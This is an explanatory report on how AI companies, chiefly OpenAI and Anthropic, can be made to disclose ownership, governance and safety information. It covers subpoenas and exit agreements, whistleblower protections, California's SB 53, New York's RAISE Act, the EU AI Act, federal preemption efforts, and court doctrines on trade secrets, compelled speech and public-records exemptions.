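One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, a group with three full-time staff that was campaigning for SB 53, California's AI safety bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who received a similar demand, said insurers then refused to cover his organization.

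Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind Encode because the group had filed a brief on Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI was countersuing Musk for what it called a campaign of harassment, and secret payments from him to its critics would have been relevant to the countersuit. The suspicion had some basis, since the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Encode and The Midas Project both denied taking his money.

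Kwon's explanation doesn't account for the breadth of the demands. OpenAI could have asked each group only about its dealings with Musk, but it also asked for messages to legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with whether Musk was paying anyone. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing within 14 days, and the company then has to persuade a judge to order compliance. This protects groups that know the rule and can pay a lawyer. The same power that made Kolter's testimony available to the public can therefore make campaigning for disclosure more expensive.

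### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees know much of this without any discovery, but until 2024 OpenAI's exit papers made it very costly for them to talk. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, believed he was giving up about $1.7 million.

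Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, they would have risked losing valuable equity by signing it.

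A company that drops its ban on criticism can still require employees to keep its information confidential. OpenAI, like most companies, does so, and an employee who wants to reveal a board paper or a contract needs a law that overrides that duty.

### Whom a protected employee may tell

One such law, the SEC's Rule 21F-17, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had done the same and had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving information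 to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. No SEC action over the complaint appears to be public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes a whistleblower protection specific to AI companies. It prohibits contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or an accountant who finds something odd in the payments between OpenAI and its nonprofit. The accountant would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

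| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | SEC staff |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, and of their contractors | Fraud and securities violations | Federal agencies, members or committees of Congress, supervisors, internal investigators |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or violations of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
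| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of laws and regulations | Government agencies, public bodies holding inquiries, their managers, colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public | Federal regulators and law enforcement, members or committees of Congress, managers and internal investigators |

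The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has covered Anthropic's employees since the company went public in November 2026. OpenAI's employees will not have the same protection until OpenAI lists its shares. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would close the biggest gap in SB 53 by covering everyone who works for an AI company. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

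No row of the table lists journalists as permitted recipients. Boeing fired two auditors for talking to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. They sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the act lists the permitted recipients and the press is not among them. The usual argument for such lists is that an official can check an allegation without exposing trade secrets if it turns out to be wrong. The First Amendment doesn't protect employees from being fired by a private company for talking to the press, because it restrains only the government.

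One exception is federal labor law, which generally lets employees below management level talk to reporters about their pay and working conditions. Another is the European Union's whistleblower directive, which now extends to violations of its AI Act and protects people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees asked their employers for similar protection, a promise not to retaliate against people who share risk-related information publicly after other channels have failed. None of the American laws in the table requires such a promise.

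Reports under SB 53 go to people who will mostly keep them confidential. Large developers must give employees covered by the act an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company is doing about a report. The developers must also brief their directors and officers on the reports every quarter. The act exempts reports to the attorney general from public-records requests, but from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of them each year.

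## Disclosure duties in AI safety laws

California's SB 53, which protects some AI safety staff who report dangers, also requires AI companies to publish certain documents. New York and the European Union have similar laws. Legislators wrote all three to make AI models safer, so a company can generally comply without publishing its accounts, its investors' veto rights or its agreements with a nonprofit parent. The laws do require some information about how a company governs itself, and from January 1, 2027, New York will also require the names of large owners.

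### Who must publish under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are businesses that control the company, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

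A startup that has raised billions from investors but sells very little is therefore not a large developer, however powerful its model. It only has to publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The revenue test doesn't produce any financial disclosure, because companies don't have to file the revenue figure it uses.

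### What a safety framework says about governance

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision.

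The framework has to cover ten topics. Most are technical, such as how the company protects its unreleased models from theft. Two are about governance. The company must describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure it follows its own procedures, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

The law doesn't specify how much detail a company has to give. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company that relies on a board committee to stop dangerous releases would probably have to mention the committee. It wouldn't have to publish the contract that gives the committee its authority, the committee's budget, or a list of the models it has delayed. Campaigners want this information about the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

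A framework has some legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. For example, if a company's framework says its safety committee must approve every new model, and the company releases one without the committee's approval, California's attorney general could sue. But this also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, California's attorney general gets confidential notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. If OpenAI's framework describes that authority, the public would also learn of a material change to it, though possibly not until a month after it was made.

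### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Under SB 53, a company may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. This is slightly stricter than the rule for contracts in a prospectus, which companies can redact without justifying each deletion. But no official has to approve redactions under SB 53 in advance.

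SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A false revenue figure would not break this rule, but a false claim about who controls the company might if the company presented that control as a safeguard. For example, a company could break the rule by saying that its nonprofit parent can block a dangerous model when the parent has no such power.

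The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both disclosures go only to the regulator, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a system of independent safety audits for AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The audits will be about safety, so they are unlikely to cover a company's finances.

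### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is largely a copy of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with SB 53. The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same ten framework topics and the same rules on redaction.

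A California framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. A company that publishes one framework for both states will presumably write it to New York's standard, so Californians may benefit too. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

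New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. (DWT describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million, but the act makes that the maximum for a first violation.)

The act also creates an oversight office called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It will collect incident reports and can write rules. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office's first full-time employee was a deputy director, Marc Gilman. Attorney General Letitia James announced her own enforcement unit in November.

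### Section 1428 of the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has a section on ownership, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), that has no equivalent in California. Under its first subdivision, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. It must also pay its share of DIGIT's costs. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register.

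The statement lasts for two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or if anything in the statement materially changes. An investor who buys 6% of a private developer would probably trigger a renewal, although the section doesn't define "material" or set a deadline for the update.

The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
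- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its large owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from officials

The rule on owners depends on whether the developer, or its ultimate parent, is private or publicly traded. A private developer must name every person or entity that beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only current beneficial owners of 50% or more.

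The drafting is careless in places. The list of former owners covers people who held 5% of "such owner or its predecessors", but the only owners mentioned before that are the developer's investors. Read literally, the text might require OpenAI to find out who used to own 5% of its investors. The legislature almost certainly meant former owners of the developer.

| Developer | Threshold | Who would probably be on the list |
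| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 5% | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, any other large investors, and former owners since early 2022 |
| Anthropic | 50% | Possibly nobody |
| Google | 50% | Alphabet, its parent |
| xAI | 50% | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI's list could be the most informative of these, because it would include any investor with 5% or more whose stake is not yet public. The five-year period also starts before the October 2025 restructuring, so the list should name the large owners of the old capped-profit business. But the section requires only names, not the size of each stake, the type of shares or what the investor paid.

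Anthropic became a listed company six weeks before the law takes effect, which raised its disclosure threshold from 5% to 50%. Which owners it must name depends on what counts as an "interest", which the act doesn't define. If an interest means a share of the company's value, the list would be empty, since the seven co-founders hold about 13% of the ordinary shares and nobody else is likely to hold half. If it includes voting power, Anthropic would have to name the founders' holding company, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote.

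The same problem affects the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose one share brings no profits. Even under the stricter 5% rule, Anthropic might not have had to list the Trust. Britain's ownership register covers anyone who can appoint a majority of the board, but New York left out this test, which is a serious omission for companies like these. The OpenAI Foundation will appear on OpenAI's list only because of its stake. If the Foundation sold that stake and kept its Class N stock, it would still choose the board, but OpenAI could move it to the list of former owners and leave it out after five years.

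Section 1428 therefore doesn't cover investor vetoes, the contracts between a nonprofit and its company, or financial accounts. DIGIT might still need some financial information to divide its costs among developers. Each developer owes a "pro rata" share, but the act doesn't specify whether that share depends on revenue, the number of developers or something else. If it depends on revenue, DIGIT would have to collect revenue figures, which it might keep confidential.

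DIGIT could also extend the form. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication duties that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to name anyone who can appoint directors or block a model's release would seem to fit that purpose, but requiring full financial accounts would be harder to defend. No draft rules appear to be public yet.

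### Whether New York's ownership lists are public

Section 1428 requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. It doesn't plainly state whether the public can also see the statements, including the owners' names.

Two parts of the act suggest that the public can see more of a disclosure statement than the company's name. The section requires DIGIT to leave developers' contact details out of what it publishes, which would hardly be necessary if DIGIT published only company names. The act also exempts safety-incident reports and assessments of internal risks from New York's public-records law, but doesn't exempt disclosure statements. Someone could therefore request an ownership list, although the company might argue that it is a trade secret.

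The opposing argument is that the legislature ordered publication of "a list of large frontier developers who have filed", which does not include their shareholders. DIGIT could settle the question with a rule or by publishing the first statements. If it publishes only company names, the public will learn little, since OpenAI and Google are already well known as large AI developers.

### The penalty for not filing

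After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one. It can also recover any unpaid share of the office's costs. A developer that refused to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 in fines, which is 0.073% of the $500 million revenue threshold for section 1428 and equal to about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

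Section 1428 allows other penalties under the act besides this one. Without them, a company that wanted to hide an investor could treat this penalty as a small fee. The attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document". A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, so a developer that fails to provide one could owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. According to EconoTimes, DIGIT handles disclosure violations and the attorney general handles failures to submit required reports, so it is unclear which of them would pursue a missing ownership list.

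The ban on operating without a statement may worry a company more than any of these fines. New York's attorney general could ask a court to stop the company under an older state law against repeated illegality. A judge would probably order the company to file its statement before ordering it to switch off its models in New York. Defying a court order is much riskier than ignoring a fine of $1,000 a day. The act gives members of the public no right to sue.

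### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, regardless of the company's location or revenue. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Much of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. Most of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

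| Information | Who receives it |
| --- | --- |
| Technical documentation on how the company designed, trained and tested the model | The AI Office, on request |
| The model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it |
| A summary of the data used for training | Anyone |
| The safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk (under the code) | The AI Office; the public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk |
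| Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The code's governance rules are more demanding than SB 53's. A signatory must decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, and who independently checks that these arrangements work. It must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and its framework must describe how it has divided these responsibilities. If OpenAI relies on the Foundation's safety committee for oversight, the AI Office can ask what staff and budget the committee has.

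Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 91, it can demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess the company's compliance with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. A company that ignores the request or answers misleadingly can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

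With a penalty of that size, a company is unlikely to refuse a request outright, but it could object that the request goes beyond what the Commission needs. Asking for the contract that gives a safety committee its approval right seems legitimate if the company has told the AI Office that the committee is one of its safeguards. Asking about an investor's veto might also be legitimate if the veto could affect decisions about safety. A general request for a company's shareholder agreements or full accounts would be much harder to justify, since the Act doesn't regulate who owns an AI company or how it raises money.

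Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers anything the Commission obtains this way. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require the list to name the developers' shareholders. The AI Office could therefore know more about OpenAI's safety committee than the public in the United States or Europe does.

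### Federal bills and the attempt to override state laws

Congress has passed no law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the main proposals concern models more than the companies behind them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill in the summer of 2026 that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, as Spangler reports. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing program that could require developers to hand over a model's code and training data. Its penalty would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's penalty for a missing ownership list.

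The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan proposal, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. It would also override state AI laws, and in June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it for that reason. StateScoop reported in November that the proposal was still a discussion draft and its sponsors planned to split it into separate bills for different committees.

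Earlier attempts to override state laws failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. A president can't repeal a state law by order, though StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

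DWT thought in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a challenge. New York has gone ahead anyway, and James has joined attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal limits on state AI rules. In an email to Spangler, a White House official complained of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". The complaint applies less to these two laws, since New York deliberately copied most of California's. It applies more to section 1428, because no other state requires the same ownership statement.

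The effect on ownership disclosure would depend on the wording. A federal standard for reports about models might not affect section 1428, because that section is about a company's shareholders. A ban on state laws that regulate "AI development", which the Trump administration has also proposed to Congress, could easily cover it, since a developer may not develop a model in New York until it has filed its ownership disclosure. A court could also strike down only section 1428, because the RAISE Act has a clause that preserves the rest of the act if one part is invalid.

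A ban limited to state AI laws would probably not affect the state charity and corporation laws that have produced the most information about OpenAI's structure, because legislators didn't write those laws for AI.

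## Legal limits: trade secrets, compelled speech and public-records exemptions

A company can ask a court to block a disclosure law. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without paying for them and forcing it to speak. OpenAI or Anthropic could raise the same constitutional objections to a law requiring disclosure of ownership or finances. Even when officials already have a document, public-records laws often let them refuse to release it.

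### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The price a company has negotiated with a chip supplier may qualify, but its chief executive's ownership of shares in the supplier probably doesn't, because competitors would gain little from knowing about it.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Their value depends on the owner's ability to keep the information from others, which publication permanently ends.

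Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data on its pesticides before it could sell them. It sued because federal law let the agency publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court considered the character of the government's action, its economic effect, and whether it upset expectations that Monsanto had reasonably relied on when it invested. The expectations decided the case, and they depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

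- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, so publication was not a taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies had marked as trade secrets. Publishing those secrets would be a taking.
- From October 1, 1978, the law gave notice that the EPA could publish health and safety data. Monsanto applied anyway, so publication was not a taking.

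Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the EPA from publishing. Monsanto had to claim compensation afterwards, because the Constitution lets the government take property if it pays.

All of this is settled law, and it gives legislators a reason to announce a disclosure duty well before it takes effect. If a company signs a contract in 2028 knowing it must publish the terms in 2029, it can't easily claim it expected secrecy, and its supplier can factor publication into the price. A law that covered contracts from 2025 would be riskier, especially if officials had promised to keep the terms confidential.

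Advance notice does not always defeat a takings claim, or a government could take any property by announcing its plans early. A 1996 Massachusetts law required cigarette companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2002, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The companies had not agreed to give up their recipes just by continuing to sell cigarettes in the state. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. The Court described *Monsanto* as a case about information on the hazards of dangerous products.

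No court has yet applied that distinction to an AI company's ownership or finances. Safety test results closely resemble Monsanto's pesticide data, so advance notice should matter a lot. Investor lists and supply contracts do not describe a hazard in the product, so a company could cite *Horne* to argue that notice alone isn't enough. The company would still have to prove that the information was a trade secret.

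The property objection is much weaker against regulator-only disclosure. A secret that goes to an official who must protect it is still a secret.

### What the government can make a company state

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and it protects companies too. Courts use three tests to judge laws that compel speech.

| What the company must publish | Test | What the government must show |
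| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual, uncontroversial information about its own goods or services | *Zauderer* | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is not broader than necessary |
| Opinions and other noncommercial speech | Strict scrutiny | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

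The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the ad to disclose this, because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding such a fact.

Most later disputes have been about the words "factual" and "uncontroversial". In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about the state's free or low-cost abortions, because the notice was about services the clinics did not provide and abortion is a controversial subject. But the Court added that it did not question factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, or long-accepted health and safety warnings.

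The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, is closer to corporate finance. Congress wanted listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies also had to state that their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 and again in 2015, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down the requirement to make that statement, which it saw as a confession of moral responsibility, but left most of the reporting rule in place. The court also limited *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale, which the Ninth Circuit has not done.

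A state may also be unable to compel a factual claim that experts dispute. California tried to require cancer warnings on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate, although the EPA did not think it likely to cause cancer. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the state in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), partly because California had less burdensome ways to spread its message. Judge Schroeder, dissenting, would have let a lower court consider the state's newest wording first.

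In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Those reports required companies to give their opinions on divisive subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce the blocked part. A disclosure law for AI companies can also face strict scrutiny if it forces a company to take a position, even if the law is framed as a transparency measure.

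### The climate-disclosure ruling of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied these tests to two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Both laws cover private and listed companies, and opponents complained of massive costs to both kinds (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026).

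The judges divided the duties by the kind of information:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys.** These are facts about its own operations that matter to investors. The duty is probably constitutional.
- **The emissions of its suppliers and customers.** These depend on other people's conduct and often have to be estimated. The duty probably fails strict scrutiny.
- **Its financial risks from climate change.** Reporting them calls for predictions and value judgments on a contested political subject. The duty probably fails too.

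The business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* that *Zauderer* did not apply. The judges did not decide that question because the duty to report a company's own emissions survived intermediate scrutiny anyway, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They accepted that California had a substantial interest in giving investors better information. They also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, and rejected the argument that the state should have covered only public companies.

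California also claimed an interest in preventing misleading speech, but this argument did less well because it lacked evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. A state that wants to require AI companies to publish their accounts would be wise to collect evidence of the benefits before anyone sues.

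By the same reasoning, a requirement that a company disclose its revenue, debts and shareholders should be at least as easy to defend as a requirement that it disclose its own emissions, since this information matters more directly to investors. A requirement to estimate its suppliers' finances would be more like the requirement to report other companies' emissions. A requirement to assess whether its investors' influence endangers the public would be vulnerable for the same reason as SB 261. These are inferences, because no court has ruled on such a law.

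The ruling may also matter for SB 53, California's AI safety law, which makes large developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge this requirement on the grounds that such assessments are predictions and that AI risk is politically contested. California could answer that the assessments concern the developer's own product and resemble the safety warnings that the Supreme Court did not question in *NIFLA*. No AI company appears to have brought such a challenge.

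The Ninth Circuit's ruling is not final, even for the climate laws. It decided only which claims were likely to succeed, and one of the three judges dissented in part. A lower court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without the rule on suppliers and customers. If it can't, the whole law could fall. Either side could ask for a rehearing until about November 23, or ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In October 2025, ExxonMobil filed a separate First Amendment suit against the two laws in another federal court in California, which must follow the Ninth Circuit.

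### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they trained it on. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI brought a Fourteenth Amendment claim in addition to its claims about property and speech.

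On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). He accepted that details of a dataset could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally. A company making this argument must persuade a judge that a particular secret exists without revealing it, though it can ask to file the details under seal.

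xAI appealed. In July, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the required summaries "classic commercial speech", since they help consumers choose between AI products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, filed a brief in favor of transparency. It argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

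The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling, and had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The climate ruling probably helps California, because a summary of training data is factual and concerns the developer's own product. But the judges in that case relied on the link between emissions and investment, while AB 2013 is supposed to help users. xAI could argue that few people choose a chatbot by its training data.

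The summaries are also vague, which weakens both objections in court but makes the summaries less useful to artists. Popular AI explains that an artist might learn the source of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

### Donors and investors

Charities can also invoke the First Amendment freedom of association, which protects people who join or support a group from unjustified exposure. California used to require charities to give the attorney general the names of their larger donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The names were meant only for the regulator, but the Supreme Court still struck down the requirement, 6–3, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

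California had collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The majority held that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to an important interest, even if it promises confidentiality. It pointed out that California could use subpoenas or audit letters when it suspected a particular charity. An attorney general can therefore still ask the OpenAI Foundation about a particular donor when there is a specific reason to.

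An AI company would seem to have a weak argument for extending this ruling to its investors, because people who buy shares mostly want a return, and American courts protect commercial association much less than political or religious association. The ruling would be more relevant to a law requiring disclosure of the names of all donors to a nonprofit parent, including those whose gifts gave them no control over the company.

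### Confidential business information in federal files

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to companies or charities, so requesters can use it to get their documents only if an agency already holds them. Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone outside the government.

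Until 2019, many courts treated financial information that a company had been forced to submit as confidential only if its release would hinder the government or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the harm test that year in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after retailers objected to a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount of food-stamp money each store received. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner has "customarily and actually" treated it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

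This test is much easier for AI companies to pass. Most of what campaigners want from OpenAI is information the company has always kept private, and that history provides most of the proof it needs.

Requesters have three replies to a claim of confidentiality, none of them very strong. First, since 2016 an agency has had to foresee some harm from disclosure before it uses an exemption, but judges disagree about whether the loss of secrecy is enough harm. Second, the information must be commercial or financial, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that reports on the race and sex of federal contractors' employees were neither. Third, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. A company can't rely on the exemptions for personal privacy, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that corporations have no personal privacy under FOIA.

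A request for OpenAI's draft prospectus would therefore almost certainly fail while the draft is under review. A company submitting a draft under the SEC's 2017 policy asks for confidential treatment, and its unpublished accounts easily meet the *Argus Leader* test. The SEC would normally let OpenAI object before any release, and OpenAI could sue to stop it.

### Requests for the OpenAI review

State law governs access to the attorneys general's files. California's Public Records Act exempts records of investigations by the attorney general's office. In 1993 the state's supreme court held, in *Williams v. Superior Court*, that the similar protection for other agencies' investigation files does not end when the investigation does. Campaigners therefore can't rely on the records of the OpenAI review becoming public once the review is over.

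No records request for the files of the OpenAI review appears to be public in California or Delaware. The papers that are public came out in other ways. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition that had petitioned Bonta, forwarded OpenAI's May 2025 letter to the journalist who wrote *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that reporters asked Bonta's office whether OpenAI had answered the questions the office sent in December 2024, and a spokesperson declined to comment on an open investigation.

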